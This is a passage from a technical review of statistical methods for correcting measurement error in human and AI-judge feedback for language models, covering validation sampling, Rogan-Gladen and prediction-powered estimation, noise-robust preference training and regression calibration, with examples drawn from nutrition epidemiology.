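Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistent annotators' ratings are skewed in one direction. But the upper limit of the scale could produce the same pattern, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering by consistency would then favour strict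 raters rather than reliable ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

The main reply comes from researchers in pluralistic alignment, who want AI systems to reflect a range of human values. They argue that disagreement can reflect real differences in values, which a developer should represent rather than remove. Similarly, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* warns against treating all variation between human labels as noise, and compares AI judges with the whole distribution of human answers.

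Asking the same raters the same question again can help show whether their disagreement is random or stable. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A. If everyone is choosing almost at random, with a 60% chance of picking A each time, a rater who sees the pair again will repeat their choice 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If instead 60% of raters firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, they will all repeat their choices. The first survey looks the same in both cases, but only the second case has a stable disagreement to represent.

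Asking raters the same question again does not show whether they understood it in the same way. One person may consistently read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they read the criteria, and testing whether groups that agree on other items answer this one differently. If the disagreement disappears once the instructions define "helpful", it was probably about the word. If it remains, a single expert verdict is a poor reference standard, because it replaces the raters' values with the expert's. The developer could instead record a separate reference for each group, or the share of people who prefer each answer after careful consideration.

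### References that share the raters' errors

A reference standard can contain random error and still be useful, as long as its error is unrelated to the error in the ordinary feedback. Naska and colleagues state that the error in a dietary reference must be independent of both what the person really ate and the error in that person's questionnaire.

The best-known test of these conditions is the OPEN study, in which researchers compared a food questionnaire and 24-hour recalls with doubly labelled water and urinary nitrogen. Kipnis, Subar and colleagues (2003), in *Structure of Dietary Measurement Error*, used these biomarkers to calculate how much questionnaire error weakens the observed link between diet and disease. If a higher intake of energy or protein truly doubled the risk of a disease, the increase estimated from the questionnaire would be at most 10%, or about 30% for protein adjusted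 for total energy.

Researchers without biomarkers would have used the recalls as the reference. Because the recalls share some of the questionnaire's bias, the questionnaire would have looked more accurate than it was. For energy-adjusted protein, researchers using the recalls could underestimate the weakening of the association by up to 60%.

*Empirical evidence of correlated biases in dietary assessment* reports a similar problem among 160 women in Cambridge, England. Under its model, questionnaire error could weaken the estimated effect of a nutrient 51% more than the standard method implied. A study would then need to be about 2.3 times as large (1.51²) to detect the effect, because the required size grows with the square of the weakening.

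Human feedback has the same problem when one annotator supplies both the rating and its check. Let s be the part of the annotator's impression that comes from a confident tone:

rating = r + s + e₁ and check = r + s + e₂

Suppose r has a variance of 1, s and e₁ each have a variance of 0.5, and all the parts are independent. When one answer's rating is a point higher than another's, its check is higher by (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.75 points on average, but its target reward is higher by only 1/2 = 0.5 points. A developer who trusted the check would overestimate the average real difference by half. They would also find no bias towards a confident tone, because s cancels when they subtract the check from the rating.

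Bennett, Little and colleagues (2011), in *Study protocol*, call a study that repeats the same instrument a reproducibility study and use "validation study" only for a comparison with a gold standard. Having an annotator mark the same answer twice under the same conditions tests only reproducibility. Adding a second annotator is better, but two people with the same training, instructions and working conditions may still respond to a confident tone in the same way.

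Sometimes the check has to come from the same person, for instance when the target reward is what that person wants. The conditions should then differ as much as possible from those of the original rating. The person could rate the answers again later, with more time and after reading the sources, with the answers in a different order and rewritten in a neutral style. If an answer's confident tone affected its original rating, the rewritten version should receive a different score.

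### Drawing the sample

An internal validation sample is a subset of the items the developer wants to correct, while an external one comes from another project. External data cost less, but they require transportability, the assumption that the same errors occur in both projects. For example, a sample of essays marked by schoolteachers may not show how contractors judge tax advice. An internal sample avoids this problem at first, but a new policy's outputs can differ enough to require another round of validation.

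Random selection is the simplest design. Two alternatives choose items by their ordinary score. Stratified sampling takes similar numbers of items from each part of the score range, and extreme sampling takes only the items with the highest and lowest scores. Both seem efficient because widely spaced points determine the slope of a line more precisely.

*Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* (Nab, van Smeden and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a simulation based on a Dutch obesity study. Researchers in that study measured every participant's waist and used magnetic resonance imaging, which is much more expensive, to measure visceral fat (the fat around the internal organs) in 40% of them. The simulation generated 5,000 datasets of 650 people for each of 40 scenarios. It estimated how strongly visceral fat affects insulin resistance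 using regression calibration, which replaces a waist measurement with the visceral fat it predicts.

| Result | Random | Stratified | Extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error compared with random, 40% validated | – | 10% lower | 12% lower |
| Mean squared error compared with random, 10% validated | – | 31% lower | 36% lower |
| Largest bias, 10% validated | 10% | −25% | −25% |
| Share of 95% intervals containing the true value in that scenario | 83% | 63% | 66% |

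Mean squared error combines variance with squared bias, so a method can do well on it and still give misleading confidence intervals. The gains were small when the researchers validated 40% of people and larger when they validated 10%, which was only 65 people. Bias was greatest when the variation in visceral fat was strongly skewed, probably because the true relationship was then curved and the fitted line depended on which part of the curve the researchers had sampled. Answer quality could be similarly skewed if most answers are decent and a few are disastrous. Nab and colleagues recommend random sampling in general.

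Differential error strengthens the case for random sampling. In another simulation, the error in waist size was related to insulin resistance through an unmeasured factor. Regression calibration then gave estimates about 35% too high, worse than the 25% bias without correction. When the researchers discarded the waist measurements and analysed only the people with scans, a random sample gave the correct estimate. The estimate was off by 10% with a stratified sample and by 30% with a sample of extremes.

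Unequal sampling is less of a problem when the goal is an average, such as a model's mean quality, provided the developer records each item's chance of selection. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, estimate the average as the mean of

ordinary score + (reference − ordinary score)/π

where π is the probability that the item gets a reference judgement, and items without one contribute only their ordinary score. If a developer checks one in ten routine answers and half of the long, confident ones, each correction to a routine answer counts ten times and each correction to a confident one counts twice. The estimate remains unbiased for the average reference judgement, whatever the quality of the ordinary scores.

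A sample of only extreme answers cannot be weighted to represent all answers, because those in the middle had no chance of selection. The textbook chapter *Two-phase random sampling* describes a similar problem in a European soil survey. Its organisers chose about 22,000 sites from a larger survey, but the selection probabilities were zero or unknown. Analysts therefore have to estimate averages from a statistical model of the soil instead of from the sampling design. For feedback, a sensible compromise is a random sample of all items plus extra items from groups where bias seems likely, with known selection probabilities throughout.

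Whoever supplies the reference judgement should not see the original score, the name of the model or the reason for selecting the item. An expert who knows that ordinary raters gave an answer 5 out of 5 may be reluctant to give it a 2, which would carry the raters' error into the reference. Even without the name, the expert may still recognise the model from its tone or formatting, so it may be worth rewriting some of the sampled answers in a neutral style.

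The developer also needs to record anything that might explain the gap between the two judgements. For each answer, this includes its length, format and tone, the model that wrote it and its position on the screen. For each rater, it includes an identifier, the time since the session began, whether they wrote the prompt and whether an AI suggestion was visible. Some of these details cannot be recovered later, and without them the developer may find a bias in the ratings without being able to explain it.

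### How much to validate

Suppose ordinary raters score n answers and experts also judge a random m of them. Instead of taking the plain average of the experts' judgements, the developer can adjust it:

estimate = expert mean + b·(ordinary mean of all n − ordinary mean of the m)

Here b is the slope from predicting expert judgements from ordinary scores. If the m answers happened to have unusually high ordinary scores, the formula lowers the estimate. *Two-phase random sampling* gives the variance of this estimate. When the supply of possible answers is very large, it becomes

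V = S²/n + (1 − m/n)·S²·(1 − ρ²)/m = S²·[ρ²/n + (1 − ρ²)/m]

where S² is the variance of the expert judgements and ρ is their correlation with the ordinary scores. The cheap scores reduce the part of the variance that they can predict, and only expert judgements reduce the rest.

Let an ordinary score cost c₁ and an expert judgement cost c₂, so that the total cost is c₁·n + c₂·m. Write f for the share m/n. The best share minimises variance multiplied by cost, which is S² times

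[ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/f]·[c₁ + c₂·f] = ρ²·c₁ + (1 − ρ²)·c₂ + ρ²·c₂·f + (1 − ρ²)·c₁/f

Only the last two terms depend on f. One rises with f and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

m/n = √[((1 − ρ²)/ρ²)·(c₁/c₂)]

With a correlation of 0.7 and an expert judgement that costs 50 times as much, this gives √(1.04/50), or about 14%. Other values give:

| Correlation with the reference | Reference costs 10 times as much | 50 times | 200 times |
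|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Use only the reference | 24% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 32% | 14% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 7% | 3% |

In the top left cell, the ordinary scores predict so little that it is better to spend all the money on experts. This is true whenever the correlation ρ is below 2√k/(1 + k), where k = c₁/c₂ is the cost ratio. For k = 50, the threshold is 0.28. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives a condition of the same form for AI judges that people check.

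Suppose ordinary scores cost $1 each, expert judgements cost $50 each and the budget is $10,000. With ρ = 0.7, the developer can buy about 1,220 ordinary scores and 175 expert judgements. The estimate is as precise as one from about 300 expert judgements alone, which would cost $15,000.

The correlation is unknown at the start, but a rough estimate is enough. If a pilot of 50 answers gave ρ = 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.52 to 0.82, and the recommended share would range from 10% to 23% over that interval. If the true value is 0.7, validating either 10% or 23% raises the variance for a given budget by less than 3% compared with validating the recommended share.

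Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the same formula in a different way, but with the ordinary score's mean squared error, which includes any offset, in place of (1 − ρ²)·S². If the ordinary scores in the example were also half a standard deviation too high, the share of answers to validate under this version would be 25% instead of 14%. The regression adjustment removes a constant offset, so it needs fewer expert judgements.

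They also show how to spend the budget when some answers are harder to judge than others. Each answer's chance of getting a reference judgement should be proportional to the typical size of the ordinary score's error, up to a maximum of 1. If raters' errors are twice as large on legal questions as on recipes, the developer should check legal answers twice as often. This saves money only if error sizes vary and the developer can predict where they are large, which is difficult before any reference judgements exist.

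A single sample often has to serve several purposes. In *Optimum Allocation in Multivariate Double Sampling for Biomass Estimation*, Ahmed and Bonham (1982) studied a Colorado rangeland where estimating the weight of plants in a plot by eye cost $0.50, and clipping and weighing them cost $5. To reach their chosen precision for every plant type, they needed to estimate 672 plots by eye and clip 99, about 15% as many. Their formula gives that share for goosefoot, the plant with the hardest precision target, but only 7% for one common grass. A developer who wants to correct ratings of accuracy, clarity and tone with the same sample also has to plan for the most demanding of the three.

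The formula is also designed for estimating an average, and detecting a bias can take more data. Suppose the gap between ordinary and expert scores has a standard deviation of 1. With 175 expert judgements, the standard error of the average gap is 0.08, so an overall bias of 0.2 would be easy to detect. If half the answers come from each of two models, the standard error of the difference between the two models' average gaps is 0.15. A bias of 0.2 in favour of one model could easily go unnoticed, and halving that standard error would take 700 expert judgements.

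## Correcting preference labels with known error rates

A validation sample holds an ordinary judgement and a trusted one for each item, so a developer can count how often the ordinary one is wrong. This is easiest when the judgement has only two possible values, as with a choice between two answers, a pass or fail verdict, or a flag on a faulty sentence. Two error rates then describe the ordinary feedback, and a short formula corrects an average for them. The corrected average is misleading when the error rates differ between models, as they will if raters or AI judges respond to length or tone.

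### Sensitivity and specificity

Suppose model A and a baseline model answer the same prompts, ordinary raters pick the better answer in each pair, and experts check some of the pairs. Taking the experts' verdicts as correct, sensitivity is the share of A's wins that the raters also record as wins, and specificity is the share of A's losses that they also record as losses. When reviewers flag errors instead of comparing answers, sensitivity is the share of real faults they flag, and specificity is the share of sound passages they leave alone. The shares of errors that people caught in the greenhouse gas experiment were sensitivities.

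Write θ for A's true win rate and p for the observed one. The recorded wins are real wins that raters recognised plus real losses that they mistook for wins:

p = sensitivity·θ + (1 − specificity)·(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If A wins 62% of the recorded comparisons, and the raters have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, A's corrected win rate is (0.62 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.32/0.6 = 0.53. Most of A's apparent lead came from losses that raters recorded as wins.

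The same error rates can also make a model look worse than it is. At a true win rate of 0.75, the two kinds of mistake cancel out. The observed rate is too high below that point and too low above it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated an AI judge with these error rates, using 1,000 ordinary verdicts and 200 validated ones. Confidence intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few true win rates. Intervals around the corrected rate contained it about 95% of the time.

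The corrected intervals are wider because they include uncertainty about the error rates. With those sample sizes, A's uncorrected interval runs from 0.59 to 0.65 and misses the true value of 0.53. The corrected interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.63, so the data do not show whether A is better than the baseline.

### When the errors favour one model

Suppose a concise model and a long-winded model each win 62% of their recorded comparisons with the same baseline. The developer pools their validation data, finds a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and corrects both win rates to 53%. But the raters like long answers, so they recognise 90% of the concise model's real losses and only 50% of the long-winded model's.

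| Model | Observed win rate | Specificity | Corrected with pooled rates | Corrected with its own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.62 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Long-winded | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

The pooled correction makes a model that beats the baseline appear tied with one that loses to it badly. This is differential error, which the pooled rates do not show because they are correct on average.

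Error rates seem to vary between models in practice. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. When GPT-4o-mini judged Claude Opus 4 against three opponents, its specificity was 0.74, 0.50 and 0.44. Each figure rests on only 40 to 50 validated comparisons, so some of this spread is chance. People's votes were also the reference standard, so if voters favour long answers, the AI judge's corrected win rates reflect that preference.

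### Prediction-powered estimation

A second method does not need the error rates at all. It starts from the win rate in the validation sample and adjusts it for how typical that sample was:

estimate = validated mean + λ·(ordinary mean on unvalidated items − ordinary mean on validated items)

Suppose the experts give A a win rate of 0.55 on the validated pairs. The ordinary raters give it 0.65 on those pairs but 0.62 on the pairs no expert checked, so the validated sample slightly favors A. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.55 + (0.62 − 0.65) = 0.52.

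Statisticians published the version with λ = 1 in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. The general version is another form of the regression adjustment that determined how many items to validate. The best λ is smaller than the slope b in that formula, because the first ordinary mean now leaves out the validated items. For right-or-wrong labels, Chen and colleagues give the value that minimises the variance:

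λ = [n/(n + m)]·θ(1 − θ)·(sensitivity + specificity − 1) / [p(1 − p)]

where n is the number of items with only an ordinary label and m is the number of validated items. With n = 1,000, m = 200 and the error rates above, this is 0.53, which makes the estimate 0.53 instead of 0.52. A poor choice of λ costs precision but does not bias the estimate, provided the developer fixes λ in advance and draws the validated items at random.

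### Precision against portability

The table applies the variance formulas from Chen and colleagues to the running example, in which the true win rate is 0.53. The last column shows how many expert verdicts would give the same precision without any ordinary labels.

| Method | Standard error | Equivalent number of expert verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' verdicts alone | 0.035 | 200 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.052 | 93 |
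| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.034 | 214 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 0.029 | 293 |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is worse than using the expert verdicts alone, and even unlimited ordinary labels would only reduce its standard error to 0.045. It uses the expert verdicts to measure the error rates but doesn't use how often A won among them. Chen and colleagues show that a maximum-likelihood estimate, which uses both kinds of information, matches the best prediction-powered estimate in large samples. They also prove that the prediction-powered estimate with λ = 1 has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect.

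Lee and colleagues asked when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats using expert verdicts alone, assuming unlimited ordinary labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena data met this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Rogan-Gladen has a larger variance, but it can use a validation sample with a different win rate. Suppose A's true win rate is 0.50 on the current prompts and 0.75 on the older prompts that the experts checked, with the same error rates on both. The win rate measured by ordinary raters is then 0.60 on the current prompts and 0.75 on the older ones. Rogan-Gladen gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.6 = 0.50, which is correct. The prediction-powered estimate with λ = 1 is 0.75 + (0.60 − 0.75) = 0.60, which is too high. Lee and colleagues found this pattern in simulations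 where only the share of correct answers changed.

That is a narrow kind of change, though. Newer prompts may also be harder to judge, and a newer model may write longer answers, and either could change the error rates. A developer who can draw a random validation sample from the current items should normally use the prediction-powered estimate, because random sampling guarantees the condition that estimate requires but does not guarantee that old error rates still apply.

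### Judges that are barely better than chance

The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If sensitivity is 0.6 and specificity is 0.5, J is 0.1, and the expected observed win rate ranges from 0.50 for a model that always loses to 0.60 for one that always wins. Raising the observed rate from 0.55 to 0.56 then raises the corrected rate from 0.50 to 0.60. An observed rate of 0.62, which could easily occur by chance in a small sample, corrects to an impossible 1.2.

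The prediction-powered estimate degrades more gently as J approaches zero, because the best λ also approaches zero and the estimate comes to rely on the expert verdicts alone. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with 2,000 items and a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the prediction-powered intervals with the best λ. The Rogan-Gladen estimate was also noticeably biased when experts had checked only 1% of the items.

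Their Chatbot Arena data show that this is a practical problem. The two AI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had J values between 0.14 and 0.46. With a tenth of the comparisons validated, the 90% intervals for a win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide under Rogan-Gladen, which is nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. With the best λ, the intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should.

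### Reusing one validation sample for several models

Expert verdicts are expensive, so a developer may want to measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and apply them to the next model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the resulting error. If the developer corrects model A with error rates measured on model B, A's estimate is wrong by

[θ_A·(difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ_A)·(difference in specificity)] / J_B

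where each difference is A's rate minus B's. In the long-winded example, applying the pooled specificity of 0.7 gives an error of 0.7·0.2/0.6 = 0.23, the gap between 0.53 and 0.30. Division by J makes any mismatch larger, and more so for a weak judge. Prediction-powered estimation offers no way around this. Fiedler shows that to share validation data between models without bias, λ has to equal 1/J, which turns the estimate back into Rogan-Gladen.

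Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, where the answer key serves as the reference standard. Two AI judges read the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. In biology, Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

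| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to 0.528 |
| Prediction-powered, separate validation | 0.149 | 0.059 to 0.237 |

The uncorrected estimate already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction more than doubled its error. The judge had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so applying its error rates on Qwen to Gemma made Gemma look far less accurate than it was. The prediction-powered estimate got the direction right with no more reference labels than the shared correction, although its interval narrowly missed the true lead. All these figures come from one random split, and the third of the questions set aside for validation may have favored Gemma by chance.

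A developer can check for problems with a shared correction by comparing J between the models, but finding no clear difference is only weak evidence that the correction is safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

All the experiments on these two corrections used AI judges or simulations of them. The algebra is the same when contractors supply the ordinary labels and specialists supply the reference labels, but the experiments did not measure how stable contractors' error rates are from one model to the next.

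### Training on labels that may be reversed

An average is enough to compare two models, but a reward learner needs a correction for each label. The simplest uses a flip rate ε, the probability that a recorded comparison names the wrong winner. In Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, the flip rate is known and the same for every label, and the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)·(loss on the label as recorded) − ε·(loss on the label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

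To see why this works, let L be the loss on the correct label and L′ the loss on its reverse. With probability 1 − ε, the record is correct and the numerator is (1 − ε)·L − ε·L′. With probability ε, the record is wrong and the numerator is (1 − ε)·L′ − ε·L. On average the L′ terms cancel, which leaves [(1 − ε)² − ε²]·L/(1 − 2ε) = L. So on average the learner minimises the loss it would have had with clean labels.

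The correction needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, where ε is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as many comparisons for a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times for 20% and 25 times for 40%. The quantity 1 − 2ε is Youden's J for a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 1 − ε, so weak labels cause the same difficulty here as in evaluation.

Chowdhury and colleagues designed the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the loss also works for reward models. In one test, they trained a language model to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the target reward and reversing 40% of the labels at random. A language model trained with a corrected reward model earned an average reward of 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.78 without the correction and 0.99 with clean labels.

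A single flip rate cannot correct a bias towards one side, and it can make the result worse. In the running example, raters mislabel 30% of A's real losses and 10% of its real wins, or 19.3% of all comparisons. A developer who corrects A's win rate with ε = 0.193 gets (0.62 − 0.193)/(1 − 0.387) = 0.70. The true value is 0.53, so the correction moves the estimate further from it. Correcting with a constant flip rate below one half always moves a win rate away from 0.5, because it reverses the pull towards 0.5 that random flips would cause.

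### Flip rates that depend on length

To remove a length bias, the learner needs different flip rates for the two directions. Let p be the probability, according to the reward model, that the shorter answer is better. Let ε₁ be the probability that raters pick the longer answer when the shorter one is better, and ε₂ the probability of the opposite mistake. Then

P(raters pick the shorter answer) = (1 − ε₁)·p + ε₂·(1 − p)

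and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice. Take a short answer that is better by 0.3, so that p = 0.574 with β = 1, and raters who pick it only 47.5% of the time because its rival is 200 words longer. Flip rates of ε₁ = 0.21 and ε₂ = 0.05 reproduce their choices, so the learner can fit the data without rewarding length. No single flip rate below one half can do this, since it would keep the share above 50%. A developer could estimate both rates from a validation sample and let them vary with the length gap.

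Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, come part of the way. They let ε vary between comparisons as a logistic function of the answers' length, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the gap between the answers' scores:

ε = σ(weighted sum of features)

The probability of a recorded label then has the same form as in the method of Luo and colleagues, with 1 − ε in place of the reliability w. The algorithm alternates between estimating ε and updating the language model. ε depends only on the average length of the two answers and the absolute difference in their lengths, so it is the same whichever answer is longer. The algorithm can therefore model long pairs, or pairs of very unequal length, as hard to judge, but it can't model raters' tendency to favour the longer answer.

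The researchers created the flips themselves, with a model that used the same kinds of features as their method. When 40% of the labels in the UltraFeedback dataset were wrong in this way, a small language model trained with their method ranked 71% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 54% for the best rival method and 48% for the loss with a constant flip rate. Without added flips, the method's lead over the best rival shrank to about two percentage points, and an AI judge rated its answers no better than those of ordinary DPO. The large gains therefore show that the method can find errors that follow its own model, but they are weak evidence of how well it handles the errors people make, especially since UltraFeedback's original labels also come from an AI model.

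### Doubly robust preference optimisation

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) deals with a different problem. A developer wants to know how often people would prefer a new language model's answers, but people have only judged the old model's. One approach trains a preference model to predict people's choices and applies it to the new answers. Another reuses the recorded choices and gives more weight to answers that the new model is more likely to write. The second approach requires the reference policy, which is the old model's probability of writing each answer.

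The doubly robust estimate combines them, in outline as

average predicted preference + average of weight·(recorded choice − predicted choice)

The second term corrects errors in the preference model if the weights are right. If only the weights are wrong, the gaps between recorded and predicted choices average to zero, so the weights add no bias. The remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors, so it disappears if either one is zero. In a test on film reviews with a known answer, the estimate had a large error only when the researchers made both the preference model and the weights wrong.

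This protects against a wrong prediction of people's choices or a wrong reference policy, but not against biased choices. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the method is designed to recover that 60% and train the language model to write longer answers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their preference model does not account for noisy labels, and suggest that accounting for them would help.

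They trained on real human comparisons of summaries and of assistant replies, and used AI judges to compare the results. For summaries, where the reference policy was known to be inaccurate, the method's answers beat those from DPO with a constant flip-rate correction 65% of the time. On a broader set of instructions, the method did about as well as the noise-corrected versions of DPO.

### Learning from copied answers

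Some feedback consists only of positive reactions. A user who copies an answer probably liked it, but a user who does not copy it may have liked it too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a copy as the product of two hidden events:

copied = (user liked the answer)·(user was inclined to react)

Copying, as a sign that a user liked an answer, has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity that varies with the type of answer. Suppose users like 70% of factual answers and 70% of conversational ones, but copy 60% of the factual answers they like and only 10% of the conversational ones. They then copy 42% of all factual answers and 7% of all conversational ones. Treating every uncopied answer as a failure would make the assistant look terrible at conversation. Dividing each copy rate by its sensitivity gives 0.42/0.6 = 0.07/0.1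 = 0.7 for both.

The method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to predict whether the user liked the answer and another to predict whether a user would react. It then counts each uncopied answer as partly positive in the next round of training. In the example, an uncopied conversational answer was liked with probability 0.7·0.9/(1 − 0.07) = 0.68, so it counts as 68% positive, while an uncopied factual answer counts as 48% positive.

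Wang and colleagues tested this on three labelled datasets by simulating which answers users would copy; they used no real clicks or copies. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the reward model explained 79% of the variance in the true labels, compared with 55% when uncopied answers counted as failures and 75% for the best competing method. On the other two datasets it explained 31% and 52%, again more than any competing method.

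The method is robust to missing positive reactions and to uneven rates of reacting, but it treats every copy as approval. It counts a misclick, or a copy made to show a friend a bad answer, as a success. Flattering answers would also gain if users copied them for the flattery. In addition, a developer can estimate only the product of the two probabilities from copying data. If users copy a type of answer 7% of the time, it could be one that 70% like but few copy, or one that 10% like and most of those copy. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that it has assigned these probabilities correctly. A developer could check them by asking a random sample of users, including those who copied nothing, whether they liked the answer.

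## Calibrating scores against the reference by regression

Sensitivity and specificity describe feedback with two possible values. For feedback with many, such as ratings and scores derived from critiques, a developer can use regression. The developer uses the validation sample to fit an equation that predicts the expert judgement from the ordinary feedback, then applies it to compute a corrected score for every item, including those no expert has seen. This method, called regression calibration, is probably the most common correction for measurement error in epidemiology. It can weight several channels and subtract the effect of length in one step, but it can mislead when a reward model is trained to predict the corrected scores.

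### From the validation sample to corrected scores

The procedure has four steps:

1. On the validation sample, regress the reference judgement on the scores from every channel and on covariates such as length: reference = a + w₁·W₁ + w₂·W₂ + v·L + error.
2. Apply the fitted equation to every item. The prediction r̂ estimates E[r | W₁, W₂, L], the average target reward of items with the same feedback and the same length.
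3. Use r̂ instead of the raw scores in the main analysis.
4. Repeat all of this on many resampled versions of the data, validation sample included, and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

Resampling matters because an error in a fitted coefficient affects every corrected score, so collecting more ordinary feedback does not average it out. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* (Wu, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in radiation studies, where one wrong parameter biases the estimated dose of everyone it applies to. *An augmented likelihood approach for the Cox proportional hazards model* (Boe and Shaw, 2023) avoids resampling by using a variance formula that treats the calibration equation and the main analysis as a single system.

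Nutrition researchers use the method mainly against attenuation, the weakening of an estimated relationship by random error in its presumed cause. If a questionnaire records W = X + e, where X is true intake, the estimated slope is λ times the true slope, with

λ = Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(e)]

If the error variance is half the variance of true intake, λ is 1/1.5 = 0.67, and the estimated slope is a third smaller than the true slope. Replacing W with the X predicted from it shrinks the differences between people by the same factor, which restores the slope.

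Keogh and White illustrate this with seven-day food diaries from 305 people with colorectal cancer and 1,222 without. In the uncorrected data, a 40% higher fibre intake was associated with 18% lower odds of cancer. A subset of 399 people had kept a second diary about four years later, and the agreement between their diaries implied a λ of about 0.67. After correction, the same difference in intake was associated with 25% lower odds. On the log scale, the estimate went from −0.193 to −0.286 and its standard error from 0.070 to 0.104, so the correction increased the estimated effect without strengthening the evidence for it.

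A second diary reveals only random error, so Keogh and White recalculated the result under several assumptions about systematic error. If diaries capture only half of a real difference in intake, the corrected result is 13% lower odds. If the errors in a person's two diaries have a correlation of 0.5, the corrected result is 42% lower odds. The diaries could not show which assumption was right, and an unbiased reference would have made these assumptions unnecessary.

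The method also assumes that the error is non-differential, meaning that the measurement contains no information about the outcome beyond what the true value contains. Nab and colleagues use data on waist size and visceral fat to show how large the error can be when this assumption fails. They estimated the association between visceral fat and insulin resistance at 27% using everyone's scans, 30% using waist size alone, and 67% using regression calibration with a random validation sample. Ordinary random error in waist size should have roughly halved the association, but it didn't, probably because waist size is also related to insulin resistance in other ways. The method therefore corrected for a weakening that had not occurred.

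Choosing the covariates takes some judgement. In the standard theory, the calibration equation must include every variable in the main analysis. Agogo, van der Voet and colleagues (2014), in *Use of Two-Part Regression Calibration Model to Correct for Measurement Error*, followed this rule in a European study of vegetable intake and mortality, and found that doing so could overfit their two-part model. Calibration with a well-chosen model roughly tripled the estimated association on the log scale, but the size of the correction depended on which covariates they included and in what form. Their reference was a single 24-hour recall, which they had to assume was unbiased.

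### Errors in a cause and errors in an outcome

In the fibre study, the mismeasured quantity is the presumed cause, whereas human feedback is an outcome, so the same error has a different effect:

| Error in the measurement | Effect if it measures the cause | Effect if it measures the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Weakens the slope | Leaves the slope unbiased but less precise |
| Scale c | Divides the slope by c | Multiplies the slope by c |
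| Nuisance feature, d·L | Distorts the slope, or gives L a false effect if L is in the analysis | Adds d to the apparent value of L |

Random error in ratings does not attenuate a reward model's coefficients, so it gives a developer no reason to divide them by λ, as the fibre study did with its own coefficients.

*Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials* (Nab, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates these effects with simulations based on a trial of iron supplements in pregnancy. The supplement raised haemoglobin by 6.9 grams per litre. Adding random error left the average estimate at 6.9 but raised the chance of missing the effect from about 20% to 38%. When the simulated measurements were also 5% too high in both groups, the average estimate was 7.2. When they were 5% too high only in the treated group, it was 13.3, because 5% of a baseline of about 120 adds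 another 6 to the difference. With this last error, a supplement that did nothing would have appeared to have an effect 48% of the time.

If the treatment is a new language model and the measurement is a rating, the last case is one where raters score one model slightly too high because of its style. A small percentage error matters because it applies to the whole score, not just to the difference between the models.

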